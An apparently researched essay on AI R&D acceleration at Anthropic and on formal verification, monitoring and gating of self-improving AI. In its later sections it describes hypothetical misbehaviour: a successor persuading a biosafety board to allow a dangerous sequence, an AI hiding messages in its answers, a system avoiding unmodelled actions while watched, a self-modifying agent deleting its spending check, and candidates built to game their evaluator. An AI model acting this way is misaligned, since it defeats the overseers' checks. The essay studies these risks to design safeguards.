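Outsiders have had to guess at most of these quantities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusual source of data. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its staff worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work occupied about two and a half people full-time and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

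The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The summary thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also gives METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

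METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and it attributes most of it to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate of AI's share as about 80%. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, instead of 1.9 times.

People still do much of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and less through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that the autonomous share will soon grow. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but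 not yet full recursive self-improvement.

The employees themselves reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave this very little weight because the answers came from quick, informal polls, and because individual productivity gains aren't the same as gains for the whole company. The two numbers needn't conflict, because if just over half of the work of making a model goes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole job goes about twice as fast.

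Counts of lines of code raise the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes from the figure that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He gives this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts an earlier estimate that AI made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. It interprets the estimate to mean that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI, and calls that very unlikely.

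Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The redactions make the estimate much less useful to someone who doesn't already trust METR, though they don't show that it is too high or too low.

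### Other explanations for the same bend

Anthropic had already published lower estimates. thezvi reports that Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7. METR's number is higher than Haiku's because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The figures are consistent, but someone who sees only the released models may well underestimate the pace. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic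 risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The estimate depends on where one places the bend in the curve. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes two calculations that Anthropic made after an earlier model, Mythos Preview. With the bend at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The 67.4 figure covers only about two months of progress, so it's much less reliable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's own figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. A commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a single jump at Mythos followed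 by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

nostalgebraist has a more serious objection. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then, but showed a very similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of the same technique a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, having found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

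METR accepts part of this. It says that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, but it still attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. If the slope has been constant since the bend, METR's account requires the other causes to have faded as the help from AI grew. That is possible, but it would be a bit of a coincidence.

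Future data should help settle whether AI assistance is the main cause. If it is, the slope should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve, whereas a one-time change in training method would leave it at its new level. Anthropic's calculation in the spring gave 1.86 and METR's in the autumn gave 1.9, which looks more like a one-time change, but the comparison is rough and METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further.

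Even an acceleration caused entirely by AI may not sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models AI progress as a network of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output grows when its input grows by 1%. Net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. The paper's back-of-the-envelope calculation suggests that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

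A simplified version shows how this fits with METR's result. Suppose that more chips and people alone would make capability grow at a rate *g*, and that each 1% gain in capability feeds back to produce a further *e*%. Growth is then *g*/(1 − *e*). If *e* is 0.5, capability grows steadily at twice the rate it would without feedback. If *e* rises to 0.75, it grows at four times that rate. As *e* approaches 1, the multiple grows without limit, and once *e* reaches 1, the process no longer needs outside inputs to keep going. So the growth rate can double while the feedback is still well short of self-sustaining, but if the feedback is getting stronger, a fairly small change in *e* could make it self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues first published their paper in July, and a later version is dated September, so both came before METR's report.

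METR accepts that the index may overstate real improvement because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, though METR also says that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Salvaggio's point about signals that stand in for human judgment applies here, since those signals are most reliable where somebody can check the answer. *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, by Hanania, cites an article by the technologist Ramez Naam as a warning that such graphs can be misleading, and says that sceptics prefer market indicators. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility by separating "narrow" gains on AI research benchmarks from "broad" gains on economically valuable tasks. This is only partly reassuring about takeoff, because narrow skill may be enough to keep the self-improvement loop going if the narrow field is AI research itself.

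### From twice as fast to a fast takeoff

Suppose going from human ability to far beyond it would take ten years at the old rate. At twice that rate it would take five years, which is still much too slow to be a fast takeoff. To make the same progress in six months, Anthropic would have to work at 20 times the old rate, about ten times METR's estimate.

The multiple may keep rising. If it is 2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third, the ten years of progress take two and a half years, and the last four years' worth happens in the final six months. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the details. So the public evidence supports a substantial acceleration at one company, probably with a large contribution from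 AI. It doesn't establish the value of *r* or show that the multiple will keep growing.

People have drawn very different conclusions from about a year of data. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario, as saying that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming in 2027 "after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly below half, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Both views require a good deal of extrapolation.

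Whoever checks a model's safety may run short of time well before a fast takeoff. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. METR spent eleven weeks estimating the pace of progress, without trying to prove that any of the models was safe. On that schedule, Anthropic seems to have finished about two more models during those eleven weeks.

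## Writing down what has to be proved

Even with unlimited time, the people checking a successor would have to decide what to prove about it, and a proof checker can't detect a bad choice. If the specification omits something that matters, the system can do harm even if the proof is correct.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out three requirements for a guarantee: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro.

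The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt, to each pair of a policy π (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system passes if the result is in a permitted range. The authors would ideally like society to choose that range by deliberation.

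Each part can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade them on separate scales:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator trained on data | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
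| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using internal states too |
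| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Testing that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

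Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 world model is rigorous, but it only covers the predictions of a black box, which may be wrong. Levels can also vary within one system. For example, engineers might model the system's sensors very strictly and the people around it more loosely.

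The paper gives a simple way to account for uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps within the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. Small uncertainties add up over many steps, as small errors do over many changes, even though the proof is always correct in this case.

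### Starting with what people can state

Most people would like to begin with the requirement "Do not harm humanity". Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm: an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an AI declines to make a drug and a patient dies. By this definition, the AI did no harm if the default is that people with this disease die, but it did if the default is that patients get the drugs that exist. Someone has to choose the default and put a value on every outcome before anything can be proved. They admit that implementing the definition in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

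A machine could instead learn the specification from human behaviour, but most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, fit more than one account of what people want. People could also specify something easier to measure, but under Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hibbard's smiling faces would be an example. The more capable the system, the more accurate the specification has to be. For the same reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. For example, an agent can fully satisfy "keep the balance at zero or above" but not "make as much money as possible".

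Tegmark and Omohundro propose leaving the vague requirements until later. It is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, or that a program must stop running after a certain date or run only within a certain area. People would write the specifications themselves, with AI helping them notice omissions. They argue that work on provable safety need not wait until someone can formalise "Don't harm humans", because easily specified requirements could already bring "huge wins".

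This seems right as a plan for research, and secure computers would be valuable whatever happens with AI. But it is a much weaker basis for allowing a takeoff. Each narrow requirement blocks one route to disaster, and the reason for demanding proof was that a system that humans could no longer correct would find any route left open. Even ten narrow proofs would not justify allowing a takeoff without a further argument that no other routes remain.

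### A synthesiser that refuses

Both papers mention machines that make DNA to order, and Dalrymple and colleagues count "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easier targets. A simplified example shows what such a proof would contain.

A customer, who may be an AI, sends the machine a string of the letters A, C, G and T. A controller compares the string with a list *L* of forbidden sequences and then either runs the chemistry or refuses. The specification is that for every string *s* that contains a sequence in *L*, the machine makes nothing. In the world model, the chemistry builds exactly the string that the controller passes on, and only the controller can start it. The verifier checks a proof that every path through the controller's code to the "start" command goes through the comparison, and that the comparison never misses a match.

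The theorem covers all strings, which no amount of testing could do, because there are about 10<sup>60</sup> strings of 100 letters. Like the theorem about the spending check, it holds however clever the customer is.

The theorem doesn't show that the list includes every dangerous sequence. A forbidden sequence of 200 letters has 600 variants that differ from it in one letter and 179,100 that differ in two. Some of these may be just as dangerous, but the machine will make any that aren't on the list. Adding every variant would block more harmless orders, and biologists have to decide which ones matter. The machine will also make any harmful sequence that is missing from the list because nobody has thought of it, and the theorem will still be true.

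Omohundro prefers a list of *permitted* sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, to a list of forbidden ones. He explains in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that this is what he and Tegmark had in mind. The machine would then refuse an unknown pathogen by default. As a gate against harmful DNA, it would be sound if the board made no mistakes, but far from complete, because it would also refuse every useful sequence that the board hadn't considered yet. This would be very inconvenient for a laboratory that designs new proteins every day.

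The theorem does not cover tampering with either list. If someone wires a switch directly to the pumps, the world model becomes false and the controller's code no longer matters. Tegmark and Omohundro would add sensors that detect tampering and then erase the cryptographic keys the machine needs, and perhaps destroy dangerous materials as well. They point out that attackers could exploit this to disable machines. The theorem also does not apply to a second synthesiser that has no controller.

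### Models and measurements that nobody has

The specification for the synthesiser is manageable because people have already decided which sequences are dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI verifies for any given sequence that the risk of harmful uses is below a conservative bound. The world model for this version would be "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology".

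Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will have such a model soon. He thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single minimal cell, which is simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require knowing its starting state. When researchers at Google mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

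Dickson argues more broadly that proofs are about symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with modelling and measurement, which he considers harder.

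He also asks how a buyer would know that their synthesiser matches the one in the proof, with no hidden switch or manufacturing defect. Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answers that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular machine, but agrees that this requires hardware people can trust. Dickson reaches a similar conclusion, that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

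### How far the replies go

Ammann's main answer to the modelling problem is that a model can be true without being exact. A model that claims only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is true whether the real value is 20 or 45. Such a model overapproximates the world, meaning it allows everything that can happen and some things that can't. A proof that covers all of those possibilities also covers the real one, and it doesn't require complete data about the starting state.

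Ammann applies this to viruses. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to take every protein that the virus codes for and every protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. This test is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is a much smaller task than Dickson's simulation because it doesn't require simulating a body, but Ammann accepts that her larger plan for using it is too hard for current capabilities. The test also addresses only one kind of harm. It checks whether a virus can enter cells unaided, so it would miss DNA that someone inserts into human cells with gene-editing tools, which Dickson had mentioned.

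A conservative model can also be too cautious to be useful. If the modellers know very little, the only model they can be sure of is one in which almost anything might happen, and then no interesting action is provably safe. Hatfield-Dodds's main doubt is whether modellers can avoid this problem. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that sound approximations will be feasible and still rule something out. Nobody can settle this in general, because bounding the temperatures in a power station is a very different problem from bounding the behaviour of a crowd.

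Another reply, from Martinez Suñe, is that Dickson unfairly takes the guarantee's supporters to want a failure rate of zero, when the specification may itself allow a small probability of harm. Dickson had already argued that knowing a synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen at most 1% of the time is much less interesting than knowing that it never does. That argument is strong against a 1% bound, which would permit a hundred pathogens in 10,000 orders, but weak against a bound of one in a billion. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. That improvement was worth having even though some bridges still fall. Still, a bound of one in a billion is only as trustworthy as the model behind it, and models are hardest to test on rare events.

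The reply that concedes most is to restrict the AI to actions that people can model. Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and other areas with solid science behind them. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The verifier would check every output before it took effect. To stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers, the verifier could also require a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or none, which conveys at most one bit of information unless the AI can also signal in another way, such as by how long it takes.

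Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but switch to the need for guarantees on the most advanced AI when discussing importance. Ammann, however, connects the two in a post, arguing that verified power grids, water supplies and software would limit the damage a rogue AI could cause.

That is a reasonable defence of verifying infrastructure, but it doesn't help much with a self-improving AI, whose main activity is research that nobody has modelled.

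Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that predicts the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. But a proof of safety needs a model that is accurate for every course of action the AI might take, while an attacker needs one that is accurate only for the course it follows. The AI's model may also be in a form that no person can audit.

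### A successor that outgrows the model

All these replies assume that the modellers know roughly what the system can do. Ammann explicitly limits her proposal to AI that may be capable of autonomous research and self-improvement, but can't yet "discover and exploit new physical principles" by computation alone. A takeoff that goes far beyond human ability could well pass that limit.

Problems may arise much earlier, when a successor simply learns a new skill. Let *A* be the set of actions in the world model. A proof shows that every action in *A* is safe. If a successor can also take an action outside *A*, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover that action. Suppose the first generation can only send strings to the synthesiser. Its successor learns to write persuasive scientific reports and convinces the biosafety board to add a dangerous sequence to the permitted list. The controller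 still works perfectly, but the specification was adequate for the first generation only because that generation couldn't influence the list.

A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than *N* bits, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for *N*. The right value is probably smaller for a more persuasive successor.

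A more capable system can also make old errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose the model is wrong about one of a million possible actions. A system that picks a thousand actions without regard to the error has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that one. A system that searches all million for the most profitable action will almost always find the error if it is profitable. The ε in the earlier formula therefore depends on the system choosing the actions as well as on the model.

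*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models with measurable errors and refine those models as they act. That would help, but errors measured in situations the old agent visited may be a poor guide to the model's errors in situations the agent's successor will seek out. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, and that errors can persist through updates.

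Dalrymple and colleagues list reusable specifications as an advantage, since each new system would take less work to verify. With self-improving systems, that makes it tempting to reuse the old specification without checking whether it still fits. Their proposal for limited deployment is a better precedent. Under it, a system runs for a fixed period and then shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The same rule could apply to every successor, with a review of the world model as well as a new proof.

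### Signs that the model no longer fits

A judge can start by asking when people last revised the world model, and for which generation of the system. If the system has gained abilities since then but the model's list of possible actions is unchanged, somebody should explain why. The judge can also ask for tests of what the successor can do and check the results for anything the model rules out, since one such result shows that the model is wrong.

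Once the system is running, a monitor can compare what happens with what the model allows. If the temperature always stays below 50 in the model but a reliable sensor reads 52, the guarantee no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues would then hand control to a simpler backup system rather than just switch the controller off, which would be unsafe in a moving car, for example. Ammann describes a version in which the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover over the next couple of steps, which is easier than proving the advanced system safe indefinitely. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but is too quick to conclude that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional on the world model and monitoring is a way to test that condition.

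A clean record is weaker evidence than an alarm. If *N* independent observations contain no violation, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*N*. Supporting a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million observations, all from the current successor. If a generation lasts seven days, that means about five observations a second, and the test finishes only when the next generation arrives. Even then, a system that knows about the monitor may avoid unmodelled actions until it has one that the monitor can't detect. The judge should also ask which effects the sensors would miss. In the synthesiser example, a monitor on the pumps would have shown nothing unusual while the successor was writing to the board.

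## Accepting a change only when a proof comes with it

Once people have agreed on a specification and a world model, they still need a rule for when a self-improving system may install a change. The strictest rule is to wait for a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves, much as the machine's proofs refer to the machine.

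### Inside the Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using six kinds of axioms:

- how each instruction changes the computer's memory;
- what each instruction costs, and which inputs count as rewards;
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs;
- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation;
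- the exact software and data the machine starts with;
- the machine's goal, in the form of a utility function, which gives a number to each state of the machine and its environment.

The axioms about the environment are a world model, which can again allow a set of probability distributions. The axioms can also include the machine's own software without circularity, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

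The searcher builds a proof line by line. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or delete a line to free memory. It can also read part of the machine's memory, including recent inputs, and add the contents as a theorem about the machine's state at that moment. No instruction lets it add an invalid line, so the machine needs no separate checker.

Alongside the proof, the searcher writes a candidate program to replace the current software. It is looking for a theorem of this form:

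*u*(run the candidate at time *t*) > *u*(keep the current software at time *t*).

Here *u* is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The time *t* is slightly in the future, because checking and switching take time. If the searcher proves the theorem before *t*, the machine runs the candidate, which may overwrite almost everything, including the searcher.

If the machine keeps its current software, the searcher may still find something better later. Suppose the machine produces 10 units a day and has 100 days left. A candidate that raises this to 12 a day would gain 200 units, but installing it would rule out a second candidate, which the searcher will find in ten days and which yields 15 a day. Waiting for the second gains 450 units, so the theorem about the first candidate is false. Schmidhuber's main result is that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal",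 meaning that switching now has higher expected utility than waiting for another candidate. He assumes only that the axioms are consistent. Consistent axioms can still be false, in which case the machine may install a change that makes things worse.

The result puts no limit on how long the first proof takes. Schmidhuber's default searcher runs many short proof-writing programs and gives the shorter ones more time. With a language of 16 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 16<sup>20</sup> of the search time, or one part in 10<sup>24</sup>. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best program would need, and the factor doesn't depend on how hard the theorem is. In this example, though, the factor is around 10<sup>24</sup>. Even if the right program needs only a thousand steps, a computer that performs a billion billion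 steps a second could take decades to find the proof.

A modern theorem prover could replace the default proof searcher, since the optimality result holds for any initial searcher. Some proofs should also be easy. To show that doubling a routine's speed is worth a moment's rewriting, the machine only has to prove that rewriting has a higher utility than not rewriting, without calculating either value. In the preprint *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say the practical difficulty is obtaining a suitable model and proof for changes to complex learning systems.

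### A valid proof of a bad change

The utility function can be any formula the designer chooses. Suppose the agent from the ledger example is a Gödel machine whose utility is the expected number of supplies it buys. It might prove that deleting the spending check would let it buy more. The proof would be valid and the rewrite optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, but the account would go below zero. The designer could add a penalty for overdrafts, but would still have to think of everything else that matters, as with any other specification.

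A machine that maximises expected utility may also accept risky rewrites. A rewrite that gains 10 units with probability 0.99 and loses 500 with probability 0.01 has an expected gain of 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, so the machine would accept it. Schmidhuber also allows utility functions that depend on the worst case, and a machine using one of these would reject the rewrite.

For safety, his variant with ≥ in place of > is more useful. The machine then accepts any change that it can prove will not lower utility. If utility is the probability that the system keeps meeting its specification, this rule acts as a safety gate.

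The Gödel machine's design does not protect the proof requirement itself. *2006* (2007), a later summary of the machine, points out that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be optimal by the given utility function. After such a rewrite, the machine may no longer need a proof for its next change. In principle, the earlier proof already covers later changes, because it compares the machine's whole future with and without the rewrite. But that comparison requires the machine to reason about successors that do their own reasoning, and Löb's theorem limits how far it can trust them.

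### A candidate that is good only if rejected

Rice's theorem applies to every automated check on proposed changes, whether or not it uses proofs, because no general procedure can decide for every program whether it is better than the current one.

Moser and colleagues show how to construct a candidate that defeats any given gate. In their simplest case, a program is good if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and bad otherwise. The current program *p* is bad because it outputs 0. The candidate *q* contains a copy of the gate and a way to obtain its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, makes possible. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*, then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

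- If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0. It is no better than *p*, so the gate isn't sound.
- If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1. It is better than *p*, so the gate isn't complete.

The gate always halts, so one of these must happen.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their explicit candidate adds a simple model of a system that games its evaluator. They also prove that no gate can do the easier task of finding one improvement on a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, even if the gate reads the code that generates the list. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, but it comes with a Lean formalization of its three main theorems, so readers mainly need to judge whether the definitions fit real systems.

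Randomness does not remove the problem. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every proposal. Each proposal then has only finitely many possible sequences of tosses, so a deterministic program could try them all and adopt the more probable answer. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible.

Secrecy doesn't help either. A proposer who can't see the gate's code can't deliberately construct *q*, but *q* still exists, so the gate still isn't both sound and complete. Secrecy is useful against a particular attacker, though less so as the attacker learns from each acceptance and rejection. (The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because it isn't a fully automated procedure.)

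### Six tasks and a time limit

The candidate *q* can do the opposite only if it has time to run the gate to the end. Suppose the gate runs each candidate for at most *T* steps and counts only answers that arrive in time. The gate then needs more than *T* steps, so a candidate that runs it can't finish in time and scores 0. If the list of proposals is finite, the gate can test them all and find one that raises the score whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues show that the limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can compute them in advance.

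This guarantee covers only the bounded score, which counts tasks solved within the time limit. The true score counts all the tasks that the program eventually solves. Suppose there are six tasks, and the original program solves all of them slowly. The gate considers three updates in turn:

| | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
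| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the program solve one of its slow tasks quickly and get another slow task wrong. The gate detects the gain but not the loss, because it had already counted that other task as a failure. It therefore accepts all three updates, and the bounded score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3, even though nobody has tried to deceive the gate.

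A longer time limit exposes the problem. If the gate allows ten minutes and the slow tasks take twenty, a test with a half-hour limit would score the original program 6 and the first successor 5. Moser and colleagues recommend using a short limit for each round and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule.

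This can also happen in real systems. The preprint survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Song and colleagues in which acceptance scores rose while correctness on an external measure fell.

### The price of a sound gate

A gate that requires a proof about the true score would reject the first of the three updates, because that update doesn't improve the true score. The gate always halts, since it only has to check the proof it receives. It is sound as long as its proof system is, but by the impossibility result it can't also be complete.

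Moser and colleagues show that the gate must miss infinitely many improvements. A computer could list every change the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs in order. But no computer can list all the improvements, because that would mean listing all the programs that never output 1, including those that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted changes would produce a complete list, which is impossible.

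A sound gate can still accept infinitely many improvements, just as there are infinitely many even numbers although they omit infinitely many whole numbers. The theorem also doesn't show that the improvements the gate misses are useful. Schmidhuber responds similarly to Rice's theorem, which deals with infinite domains. He considers these irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. That is a fair answer about what is possible in principle, but even a finite set of cases can be far too large to check.

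Schmidhuber also says that if there is no proof of a rewrite's usefulness, then humans can't do much either. This is less convincing, because people often adopt changes on evidence alone. A company with strong evidence for a change but no proof has a reason to skip the proof requirement, especially if a competitor doesn't have one.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, another preprint, applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether a safe system will remain safe after its next modification. It reaches the more drastic conclusion that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing in any meaningful way.

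No algorithm can answer the question for every self-modifying system, but developers can choose a system for which the answer is easy. If every successor has to make its payments through the same spending check, the rest of the system can keep changing forever without the balance ever going below zero. The preprint reasonably treats such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but a restricted system may still be very capable.

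### Unlimited improvement on a limited budget of risk

Many developers would accept a small risk if it stayed small over the system's whole life. Arsenios Scrivens has written two unreviewed preprints on whether a gate can limit total risk without eventually stopping improvement.

The theoretical one, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, sets two conditions. Let δ<sub>n</sub> be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*th change if it is unsafe, and let *a*<sub>n</sub> be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The sum of all the δ<sub>n</sub> must be finite, and the sum of all the *a*<sub>n</sub> must be infinite. A constant δ of 0.001 fails the first condition because the sum grows by 1 every thousand changes. If δ<sub>n</sub> is 0.01/*n*<sup>2</sup>, the sum never exceeds 0.017. A gate that rejects everything would also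 meet the first condition, but it would fail the second.

A classifier has trouble meeting both conditions when safe and unsafe changes look alike. Suppose that its measurements of the two kinds follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. The best possible classifier then has these rates:

| Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.009% |

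At the strictest setting, the classifier would accept only about 87 out of a million safe changes. Scrivens proves that if δ<sub>n</sub> falls at least as fast as 1/*n*<sup>*p*</sup> for some *p* above 1, the sum of the *a*<sub>n</sub> is finite, so improvement eventually stops. He concedes that a classifier could in principle meet both conditions if δ<sub>n</sub> falls more slowly but its sum is still finite. The result also doesn't apply if safe and unsafe changes are perfectly separable.

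Scrivens concludes that safety gates should rely on verification instead of classification, but the two approaches differ less than this suggests. His impossibility proof assumes that any group of changes likely to include safe ones may also include unsafe ones. A verifier contradicts this assumption by identifying a group that contains only safe changes. The important question for either kind of gate is whether anyone can identify such a group.

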